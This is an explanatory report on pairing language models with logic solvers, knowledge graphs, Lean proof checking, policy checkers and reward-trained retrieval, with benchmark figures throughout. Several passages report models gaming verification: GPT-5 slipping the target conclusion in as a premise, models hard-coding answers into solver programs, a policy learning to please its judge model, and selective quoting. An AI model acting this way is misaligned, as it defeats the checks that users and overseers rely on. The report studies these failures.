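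| Problems | Chain of thought | With solver | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (computer-generated deductions) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter (computer-generated deductions) | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
| FOLIO (deductions written by experts) | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| AR-LSAT (US law school admission test) | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

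The average gain is about five percentage points. On PrOntoQA, the solver ran every translation but still gave the wrong answer 17% of the time, so the errors must have come from the translations. On AR-LSAT, two thirds of the translations did not run, and for those the system fell back on chain of thought. Of the translations that ran, 60% led to the right answer, though the questions GPT-4 could translate may have been the easier ones.

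Pan and colleagues also returned the solver's error messages to the model so that it could revise its formulas. On FOLIO this raised the share of formulas that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can identify faulty syntax but not mistakes in meaning, such as GPT-4's confusion of "above" with "below" in one of the puzzles.

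In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) also gave GPT-4's formulas to a theorem prover, which raised accuracy on ProofWriter by 26 points, to 98.3%. On FOLIO the prover made no significant difference to accuracy (72.5%, against 75.3% for chain of thought), but it led to fewer wrong "true" or "false" answers. With the prover, GPT-4 answered "true" or "false" to 41% of the problems, and 93% of those answers were right. With chain of thought it did so for 59%, and 81% were right. That is about 3 wrong answers of this kind per 100 problems with the prover and 11 without it. The prover returned "uncertain" more often because translations tend to lose information and seldom add any, so the system behaved much like a model trained to abstain.

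### When a translation reverses a rule

Suppose an assistant has two premises, "Only managers approve refunds" and "Dana approved a refund". A correct translation is

∀x (ApprovesRefunds(x) → Manager(x))

ApprovesRefunds(Dana)

The formula on the first line means that anyone who approves refunds is a manager. To test whether Dana is a manager, a prover assumes that she isn't and looks for a contradiction. The rule then implies that she does not approve refunds, which contradicts the other premise, so the prover concludes Manager(Dana).

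Now suppose the model mistranslates the rule as "All managers approve refunds":

∀x (Manager(x) → ApprovesRefunds(x))

Assuming that Dana is not a manager no longer leads to a contradiction, because this rule doesn't prevent other people from approving refunds. Dana could be a clerk, for example. Assuming that she is a manager doesn't lead to a contradiction either, so the prover returns "uncertain".

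Here the mistranslation only loses a correct conclusion, but it can also produce a false one. If the assistant learns that Lee is a manager, the reversed rule proves that Lee approves refunds, although the original sentence allows for managers who never do. The solver doesn't reject the formulas because they don't contradict each other.

Models also reverse rules when they reason in text. In a FOLIO problem, students with an F1 visa need to apply for a permit if they want to work in the United States, and Mike needs to apply for one. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, but the premises allow for him having another kind. A prover would not draw that conclusion from a correct translation, but the model could still reverse the rule when translating it.

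Newer models translate better, though not perfectly. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on translating 303 logic problems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proving them. When the models did both in one pass, between 94% and 98% of their true-or-false verdicts were right. Kim and colleagues suspected that models would distort the premises to make a proof work, but found no systematic sign of this, even with prompts designed to encourage it.

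Separating translation from proof did not make the translations more faithful. When the models had to commit to a translation before starting the proof, GPT-5 added premises at the proof stage in 107 cases over three runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the added premise was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. Software can find such additions by comparing the two versions of the translation. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation at the proof stage, but its translations contained errors that are harder to find. In one problem it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the change.

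### Queries over a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as named links between entities, such as "Gustave Eiffel – born in – 1832". Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, is a large public example. A language model translates a question into a pattern with blanks, and a query engine returns every set of entities that fills them.

One of the three boxers in the FACTS question is a Moroccan who competed in the light welterweight event at the 1960 Olympics. The query for his year of birth could be

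?boxer – competed in – light welterweight boxing, 1960 Olympics

?boxer – represented – Morocco

?boxer – born in – ?year

The engine looks for a boxer who fits all three lines, so the three facts don't have to appear together on one page, and none of them has to be stored in the model. After similar queries for the other two boxers, a program can add up the years.

A graph query can supply facts the model lacks and combine them exactly, but only if someone has entered them in the graph. A graph may record that a British boxer took part in the Olympics but not whom he defeated. As with repeated searches, a question that needs several links cannot be answered if any one is missing. The model also has to pick the right entity, since a graph may contain several people called Tommy Morgan.

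When a query returns nothing, the fact may be false or simply missing from the graph. A company can reasonably treat its list of current managers as complete and conclude that anyone not on it isn't a manager. For a public graph, it is safer to treat a missing link as unknown rather than false.

Graph-based retrieval uses a graph to find evidence for a model to read. A language model first extracts entities and the relations between them from a collection of documents, and software joins these into a graph. To answer a question, the system finds the question's entities in the graph, follows their links, and adds the connected facts or passages to the model's input. This can bring together facts from documents that have few words in common. But the model still writes the answer, so it can misuse this evidence as it can any other retrieved text. Extraction errors can also put false links in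 the graph.

### Errors that remain

Symbolic engines remove arithmetic mistakes and invalid deductions. They also reduce inconsistency. A chatbot might tell one employee that Dana can approve refunds and tell another that she can't, but an engine that always uses the same formulas will give both employees the same answer.

The formulas must not contradict each other, however, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A prover given "Dana is a manager" and "Dana is not a manager" could derive the false claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. Developers therefore need to check that the premises are consistent before trusting a proof.

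Even consistent premises can be false, for instance because of a misprint in a source. Premises can also be missing because people consider them too obvious to mention. In one of Olausson and colleagues' examples, the premises state that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry is a person. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness when models wrote whole sets of rules for answering questions. GPT-5's rules correctly answered only 41.8% of the questions in GQA, a set of questions about photographs. In most of the failures, the rules produced no answer rather than a wrong one.

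Some questions are hard to put into formal language. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on EntailmentBank, which requires building a conclusion from facts in natural language. Its accuracy was 81.8% with chain of thought but 27.4% when it had to write the problem in Prolog, a logic programming language. They attribute such failures to unstated rules, complicated sentences, and statements about what is possible or necessary.

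The rule about refunds shows why statements of this last kind are hard to translate. If "only managers approve refunds" describes what actually happens, Dana must be a manager. If it is a company policy, she could be a clerk who broke it. A translator has to choose between these readings, but can't tell from the sentence alone which is right.

Finally, turning the result back into text can introduce errors. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) examines cases where the answer a user receives differs from the solver's verdict. A fixed template avoids this for simple verdicts such as "true" and "false".

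### Cyc and the case for explicit knowledge

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in formal logic. It is meant to contain the facts that people leave unsaid, like those needed in Harry's case. An inference engine then works out what follows from them.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) present Cyc as a remedy for the unreliability of language models. They argue that language models learn to produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. With Cyc, a user can inspect every step of an argument and see where each piece of knowledge came from.

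Lenat and Marcus also discuss a trade-off between how much a logic can express and how fast an engine can reason in it. Reasoning over knowledge graphs is fast, but a simple link between two entities can't easily express a statement about another statement, such as "Dana believes that only managers approve refunds". They report that Cyc can reason in a much more expressive logic in real time, and conclude that trustworthy general AI will need to combine language models with formal reasoning.

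A record of each step makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't make the premises true, and people can enter false facts by hand too. Cyc's abilities are also hard for outsiders to assess. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) shares Lenat and Marcus's doubts about language models, but notes that Cyc is proprietary and complex and has had a lukewarm reception outside the company that develops it.

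### Whether reasoning models still need solvers

Lenat and Marcus wrote before developers began training models to reason at length, and the newer models can solve many problems that earlier ones could not. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (March 2026) tested 51 models on logic puzzles. Those released before late 2024 solved almost none, and OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, solved 3%. Progress has been rapid, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved only 20% of 300 puzzles when asked directly.

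A solver is most useful when there are many possibilities to search. He and Wang used Zebra puzzles, which give a list of clues and ask who lives in which house and owns which pet. A puzzle with four houses and four features has 24⁴, or 331,776, possible arrangements. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of all the puzzles with chain of thought and 71.7% when it wrote constraints for a solver. Without an example showing how to turn each sentence into a constraint, it solved only 38.1%, often because it wrote step-by-step code that skipped part of the reasoning. On GSM8K, where the reasoning is short, chain of thought scored higher than zero-shot Python (94.6% versus 87.7%).

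Because GPT-4o was not trained to reason at length, these results may overstate what newer models gain from a solver. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) tested models, including reasoning models, on four kinds of constraint problem. Overall, they did worse when they wrote formal programs than when they solved the problems directly. Translation also became less accurate on larger problems, although it was expected to cope with them better than direct solving because a translation's length should grow only with the length of the question. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, its accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half of that on the fifth with the fewest. The accuracy of direct solving also fell quickly, except on the easiest kind of problem. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning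 Formalizers* (2026) found that the expected benefits of translation don't always appear in planning either.

Small models might have more to gain from translating problems into programs or logic, since they reason less well, but they may also be too weak to do the translation. In He and Wang's study, the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama improved from 22.1% to 38.9% on GSM8K when it wrote programs. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports severe translation failures for a Phi model and no advantage from the solver for a Qwen model, which already did well by answering directly.

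The evidence for giving reasoning models an ordinary code interpreter is stronger. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, found that a model with Python clearly outperformed the same model using only text on difficult mathematics. They measured how often at least one of several attempts was right, so the result shows what a model can solve given several tries, not how reliable a single answer is. They also argue that code makes some solutions practical that would take far too much text to write out.

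Moving 15 discs from one peg to another in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, moves. A program of a few lines can list them all, but a model without a program has to write out each one. Reasoning models fail at this puzzle once it has enough discs, and researchers disagree about the cause. A common explanation is that the models can reason but run into limits on the length of their output. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tests this explanation by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages.

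Access to a code interpreter can also make a model's reasoning worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that models sometimes ran repeated numerical checks when the problem required a proof. Checking that a formula holds for the first thousand whole numbers doesn't prove that it holds for all of them. The more often the models used the tool, the less coherent their reasoning became.

Even where a solver adds no accuracy, it could make an answer easier to verify, because a person can compare the formulas with the original question. This works only if the solver, rather than the model, finds the answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) found that reasoning models often try out values before writing the program, and in many cases reach the full answer. If the model then builds that answer into the program, running the program only repeats it, including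 any mistake. This solver-like behavior was more common with Python than with Z3, a constraint solver, or PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. A developer who wants an independent check therefore has some reason to ask for constraints instead of general-purpose code, and to reject programs that contain the answer.

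## What proof checkers and policy checkers guarantee

A symbolic engine can also check an answer that a language model has found. Mathematicians use proof assistants such as Lean for this, and some companies use solvers to check a chatbot's answers against their written policies. Both kinds of checker offer a guarantee that a language model alone can't give, but the guarantee applies to a formal version of the statement, which may differ from what a person wrote or meant.

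### How Lean checks a proof

To prove in Lean that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, the user first writes a formal statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real number x ≥ −1. A proof could then use the factorization (x − 1)²(x + 1), which isn't negative because a square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1.

Lean expands these instructions into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules of logic. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote it.

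The kernel itself could contain a bug, but its small size makes it easier to inspect. Other programmers have also written separate checkers that can test the same proofs. The Lean website mentions a public benchmark of these checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena.

A user can also leave a gap on purpose by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step or by adding the missing claim as an axiom. Anyone relying on a Lean proof should check that it contains neither. They also need to read the formal statement, because Lean can't check whether it expresses the theorem the user intended. If the user typed +2 instead of +1 at the end of the polynomial, the kernel would accept a valid proof of the altered claim.

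### AlphaProof

Developers can also use Lean's checks to train a model. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained this way. AlphaProof searches for a proof in Lean, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to find proofs that the kernel accepts. Human raters sometimes prefer a convincing but wrong argument, but such an argument gets no reward in this kind of training.

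The method needs far more formal statements than people have written. According to Nature Asia (2025), Google DeepMind therefore used software to translate mathematical problems into 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations do little harm at this stage because the model can still learn from trying to prove or refute a statement that differs from the original problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) equates this with silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, so the result shows how well the systems prove correctly stated theorems, but not whether they can state them correctly.

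### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal model, each with a machine-checkable formal proof, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts with much less verification. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos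 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and hypotheses. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

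The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the error rate is unknown because specialists had examined few of the others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), so the 42% figure is a poor guide to any particular subject.

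Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This list would help outsiders judge the model's reliability, especially if it included faulty proofs that OpenAI had discarded.

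Checking the remaining manuscripts by hand will be slow. Infobae reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and that another dismissed some of the texts as "AI garbage". Poor writing makes errors in a proof harder to find, even though it doesn't make the proof wrong. A Lean proof avoids this difficulty, but only for the statement it proves.

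### A verified theorem with a different written proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model spent about 88 hours on the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof.

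Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that a written proof and its formal version may not match. They illustrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty written proof that factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct factors and produced a proof that Lean verified, although the written proof was still wrong.

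In the Navier–Stokes case, one lemma in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. The Lean version also uses a different argument from the written proof to estimate the effect of pressure in the fluid, and gets a different bound.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to build on the paper, because anyone who uses the bound with four extra derivatives is relying on a claim that the cited Lean result doesn't establish.

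A formal proof can differ from the written argument it translates because a model can keep revising its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the proof establishes the formal theorem, but doesn't compare it with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Companies often want a chatbot to answer questions based on a written policy, such as the rules on leave or refunds. Amazon sells a tool for checking such answers, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models.

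A language model first turns the policy document into formal rules that a solver can read. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the underlying method, in which each rule is written both formally and in ordinary language. When the chatbot later answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into stated facts, such as a person's length of service, and claims, such as their right to take leave.

The solver then tests each claim the way the prover tested whether Dana is a manager, by assuming first that the claim is false and then that it is true. The claim is valid if only the first assumption contradicts the rules and stated facts, invalid if only the second does, and undetermined if neither does. If both do, the rules and facts contradict each other, and someone has to correct them before any verdict is useful.

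### What a figure of 99% can mean

Amazon advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for the checks, which is a best result rather than a typical one. Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right, but the research behind the product emphasises soundness, a narrower measure. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that ARC, a research system with the same two stages, exceeds 99% soundness on its developers' benchmarks, meaning that it almost never approves a statement that doesn't follow from the policy.

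A soundness figure doesn't show how many correct answers a checker fails to confirm. Suppose a chatbot gives 800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones. One checker approves 400 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. Another approves 760 correct answers and the same 2 wrong ones. Both approve 1% of the wrong answers, but the first leaves half of the correct answers unconfirmed and the second leaves 5%.

A company therefore also needs to know what share of correct answers the checker approves, measured on questions like those its customers ask. If an employee has to review every unconfirmed answer, the first checker in the example leaves 598 of every 1,000 answers to review, and the second leaves 238.

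This drawback appears in other fields too. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) used a solver to test whether the diagnoses in a model's radiology reports followed from the findings in the same reports. Filtering out unsupported diagnoses made the remaining ones more reliable, but also removed some correct ones. The solver can't check whether the model described the scan correctly.

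### A wrong rule at exactly 12 months

Suppose a company's policy grants study leave after "more than 12 months" of service. An employee with exactly 12 months asks whether she is entitled to it, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The verdict depends on how the language model encoded the rule:

| Encoded rule | Verdict on "yes" |
|---|---|
| Leave if, and only if, service > 12 months | Invalid |
| Leave if, and only if, service ≥ 12 months | Valid |
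| Leave if service > 12 months | Undetermined |

The first rule is the natural reading of the policy. The second changes "more than" to "at least". Assuming that the employee has no right to leave then contradicts her 12 months of service, so the solver validly derives that she is entitled. The checker therefore approves the wrong answer and would reject the correct one, "no". The third rule covers people with more than 12 months of service but omits "only if", so it doesn't settle her case.

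The first two rules give different results only for people with exactly 12 months of service. A company could test the checker on hundreds of employees with 6 months or 3 years of service and never notice the mistake. The company is more likely to find it by testing values just below, at and just above each limit in the policy, here 11, 12 and 13 months.

### The conditional guarantee

A proof checker or policy checker guarantees that the conclusion holds if the premises are true, the translation is faithful, and the checker works correctly.

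Mathematicians widely accept Lean's standard axioms, so the main doubt is usually whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. In a policy check, the premises may also be wrong, since the document may be out of date or the employee may have given the wrong starting date. The checker can then approve an answer that follows from the premises but is false.

The condition also limits how often the checker can approve false answers. Suppose a premise is false for 2% of questions, the translation is unfaithful for 5%, and the solver makes no errors. The checker can approve false answers to at most 7% of questions. But if it approves only half of the answers, false answers could make up as much as 14% of those approved. The actual share would probably be lower, because many mistranslations lead to a rejection or no verdict.

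*Position* (2026) argues that putting a language model in front of a sound checker leaves the checker's guarantee intact. Lean accepts only valid proofs of the formal statement it receives, however badly the model translates. If another neural network judges the proof instead, soundness becomes probabilistic. *Position* adds that even strong neural judges accept too many errors to keep violations below 1%. This is a good reason to use a symbolic checker for the final step, but a symbolic checker doesn't make the translation more faithful.

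### Measuring and checking translations

The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of faithfulness. The mistaken leave rule gives the right verdict for nearly every employee, so it would score highly on a test based on verdicts. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a model to recognise wrong translations even when they don't change the verdict.

Kim and colleagues measured this more directly in an experiment in which GPT-5 added premises after committing to a translation. The 107 cases are about 12% of attempts if each of the three runs covered all 303 problems. This figure excludes premises that were wrong from the start.

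Repeated translation can find some translation errors. A developer has a model translate the same sentence several times and uses a solver to check whether the results are equivalent. If one version has service > 12 and another has service ≥ 12, the solver can return 12 months as a case where they differ, and a person can decide which version is right. If each translation independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, three translations would all be wrong only 0.1% of the time. In practice, versions from the same model may share a mistake, particularly if the sentence is ambiguous.

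Back-translation turns the formula back into ordinary language so that it can be compared with the original. In the leave rule, a back-translation of "at least 12 months" would reveal the mistake. But the model could translate the faulty formula as "more than 12 months", and the mistake would be hidden. Bastounis and colleagues make the same objection for mathematics, since someone still has to establish that the back-translation is faithful. They found the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof by comparing both versions in detail, with the help of ChatGPT, and describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

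A reviewer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can skip the Lean proof, which may run to thousands of lines, but has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. For people who don't read formal languages, *LLMs + Security = Trouble* describes Astrogator, a system whose query language is precise enough for a checker but close enough to ordinary language for a user to confirm. The paper expresses doubt that people who let a model write their code will have the patience for this kind of checking.

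No algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that this task is even harder than the halting problem. Like the other impossibility results, theirs concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how often a translation fails. The people who wrote a company's policy can also easily remove many of its ambiguities. Someone unsure whether "after 12 months" includes the anniversary can ask them to clarify it in the document before software translates it.

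## Experiments that combine the approaches

These approaches remove different errors, so combining them should in principle make a system more reliable than using one alone. For instance, a search could find a company's accounts, and a solver could check a growth rate calculated from them. But an error in one part can carry over into the next, as when the solver receives figures for the wrong year. To find out what each part contributes, researchers run ablations, in which they remove one part or replace it with something simpler and repeat the test.

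### Retrieval with human preferences

OpenAI's *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, first learned to reproduce the searches, clicks and answers of contractors who used a text-only browser to answer about 6,000 questions. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on most of these comparisons. The contractors saw the quoted passages next to each answer, which made checking easier.

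OpenAI then used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for reranking, in which the model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In comparisons with the imitation model's answers, people preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers 58% of the time and the reranked answers 68% of the time. Doing both was hardly better than reranking alone. The reranked answers also beat the contractors' own answers 56% of the time, which imitation alone would be unlikely to achieve.

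These figures measure preference, and OpenAI did not directly test whether the model invented less than GPT-3, because contractors found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 75% of *WebGPT*'s answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. GPT-3 did worse on both measures, but it had neither the search engine nor the extra training, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

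DeepMind's GopherCite allows a closer look at preference-based fine-tuning. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a 280-billion-parameter model that sends the user's question to Google, reads the results and backs its answer with one word-for-word quotation. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply) and whether the quotation supported the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed both tests for each version of the model, all of which could read search results.

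| Version | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of well-rated answers | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Imitation, reranked | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Reranking by the reward model added almost 30 points on short questions, bringing GopherCite close to the 83.5% that raters gave human-selected answers and evidence. With only 115 short questions and 121 requests for explanations, most of these percentages have a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference between the two reranked versions on short questions could be due to chance.

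The reward model also helped GopherCite decide which questions to decline. When it declined the 30% of questions on which its answers scored lowest, more than 90% of its remaining answers to short questions and more than 80% of its remaining explanations passed both tests.

### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true, so at least 36.9% were plausible, supported and false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

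The original model, without search, gave true answers more often than GopherCite, 31.0% of the time, but partly because its answers were less informative. Its answers were both true and informative 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% for GopherCite, so search and preference training together made almost no difference on this measure.

Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation encourages such errors. Hardly anyone has written that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system will struggle to find a quotation for the true answer but can quote the advertising slogan to support the false one. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because it could quote an article debunking the myth that they use 10%. Other true statements are hard to support with any short quotation. For example, to show that no US president was ever an AI researcher,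 a system would have to check every president's occupations.

*WebGPT* gave true answers far more often than GopherCite on the same benchmark. This may be partly because OpenAI instructed its contractors to prefer trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned. However, the two teams scored the answers differently, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of the instructions. The instructions also didn't always work. In one answer, *WebGPT* stated that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

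Both systems can also quote selectively. GopherCite's reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not penalise an answer for leaving out a sentence that contradicted the answer. OpenAI warned that its method rewards references that contractors find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. One proposed remedy is to have a second model look for quotations that count against the claim.

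### Retrieval with rewards for correct answers

A developer can avoid some of these problems by rewarding correct answers instead of convincing ones. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search while they reason. Each query returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model can search repeatedly before it answers. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches a listed answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the model searched for.

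Each attempt includes retrieved passages that the model did not write. Jin and colleagues excluded these when they adjusted the weights, because a correct answer would otherwise also have trained the model to produce them. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on seven sets of questions with this exclusion and 34.3% without it.

They also tested search and reinforcement learning separately, using the same passages and training questions. The table shows the larger model's percentage of exact matches. Most questions in Natural Questions require one fact, while those in MuSiQue require several.

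| Version | Average of seven sets | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18.1 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| One search, no extra training | 30.4 | 34.9 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 27.6 | 29.7 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 43.1 | 48.0 | 19.6 |

On average, search alone added 12.3 points and reinforcement learning alone added 9.5. Together they added 25.0, slightly more than the sum. On MuSiQue, the combined gain was 16.5 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains, probably because a model has to learn to use the result of one search to write the next query. Two methods that told the untrained model to search repeatedly averaged 20.6% and 23.9%, lower than with a single search.

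However, this comparison is flawed because the versions with reinforcement learning started from the base model, while the others started from one that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions. When Jin and colleagues used the instruction-trained model throughout, the combination reached 38.5%, a gain slightly smaller than the two separate gains added together. The safer conclusion is therefore that the two benefits roughly add up. The smaller model also gained less, with its best combined version scoring 33.6%, against 27.0% for a single search.

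The reward gives no credit for "I don't know", so it encourages guessing, just as ordinary benchmarks do. The best version failed to match the answer key on 57% of questions. Most of those failures were probably wrong answers rather than abstentions, although exact matching also rejects some correct answers that are worded differently. TruthRL used a reward that scored abstentions above wrong answers, which reduced errors even when the model had documents, but it did not train the model to search.

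### Rewards for using the evidence

A model trained only on final answers can answer correctly without using the passages it retrieved. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether the reasoning after each search drew properly on those passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one fact, Search-R1's reasoning did so only 56.4% of the time.

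They then trained a new version, VERITAS, with the reward

exact match + 0.05 × (reasoning uses the evidence) + 0.02 × (answer appears in the reasoning).

They also tried each of the two small terms on its own. The judge was too slow and expensive to run throughout training, so they trained a smaller model to imitate its verdicts on 24,000 examples. On 100 further examples, the smaller model agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time.

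The table gives average percentages over the same seven sets of questions. The versions that reward use of evidence omit the term for whether the answer appears in the reasoning.

| Reward | Correct answers | Reasoning uses evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1 | 60.8 |
| Correct answers and layout | 43.6 | 36.3 |
| Correct answers and use of evidence, phased in | 44.7 | 69.7 |
| Correct answers and use of evidence from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 |

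Adding a reward for correct formatting left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the use of evidence by 40%, a drop that accuracy scores alone would not have revealed. In the transcripts, the model trained with this reward often went from one search to the next without discussing what it had found.

Rewarding the use of evidence raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Three runs with different random seeds scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so this small gain is probably real. The improvement in the use of evidence is harder to trust, because the same small model gave the rewards during training and scored the results afterwards. The policy may partly have learned to write what that model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this when they applied the reward from the start, which gave the highest evidence score but lower accuracy than phasing it in.

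They conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers, but the results on individual question sets give little support for this. On Natural Questions, use of evidence rose by 17.1 points but accuracy rose by only 0.4. Accuracy rose more on 2WikiMultiHopQA, by 4.2 points, even though use of evidence rose by only 0.5. The reward may have improved accuracy in some other way, such as by changing how the model searched.

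*VeriCite* (2025) checks statements against the retrieved passages when a system answers instead of during training. It uses an entailment model, a network that judges whether one text follows from another. In a test with Llama 3 8B, removing this check hardly changed how often the answers were correct but made the citations less reliable, so the check mainly helps readers who intend to follow the citations.

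Neither method checks whether the retrieved page is correct. VERITAS's training penalises answers that don't match an answer key, including wrong answers drawn faithfully from a false page. Once people use the system, there is no answer key to check against.

### Retrieval with formal checks

*VeriFin* (2026) describes a system that checks numerical claims about companies. The system takes figures from official filings in XBRL, a format that labels every number in a company's accounts so that software can find it. It then works out which calculation the question requires and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the claimed result satisfies it. The system can abstain if the evidence is insufficient.

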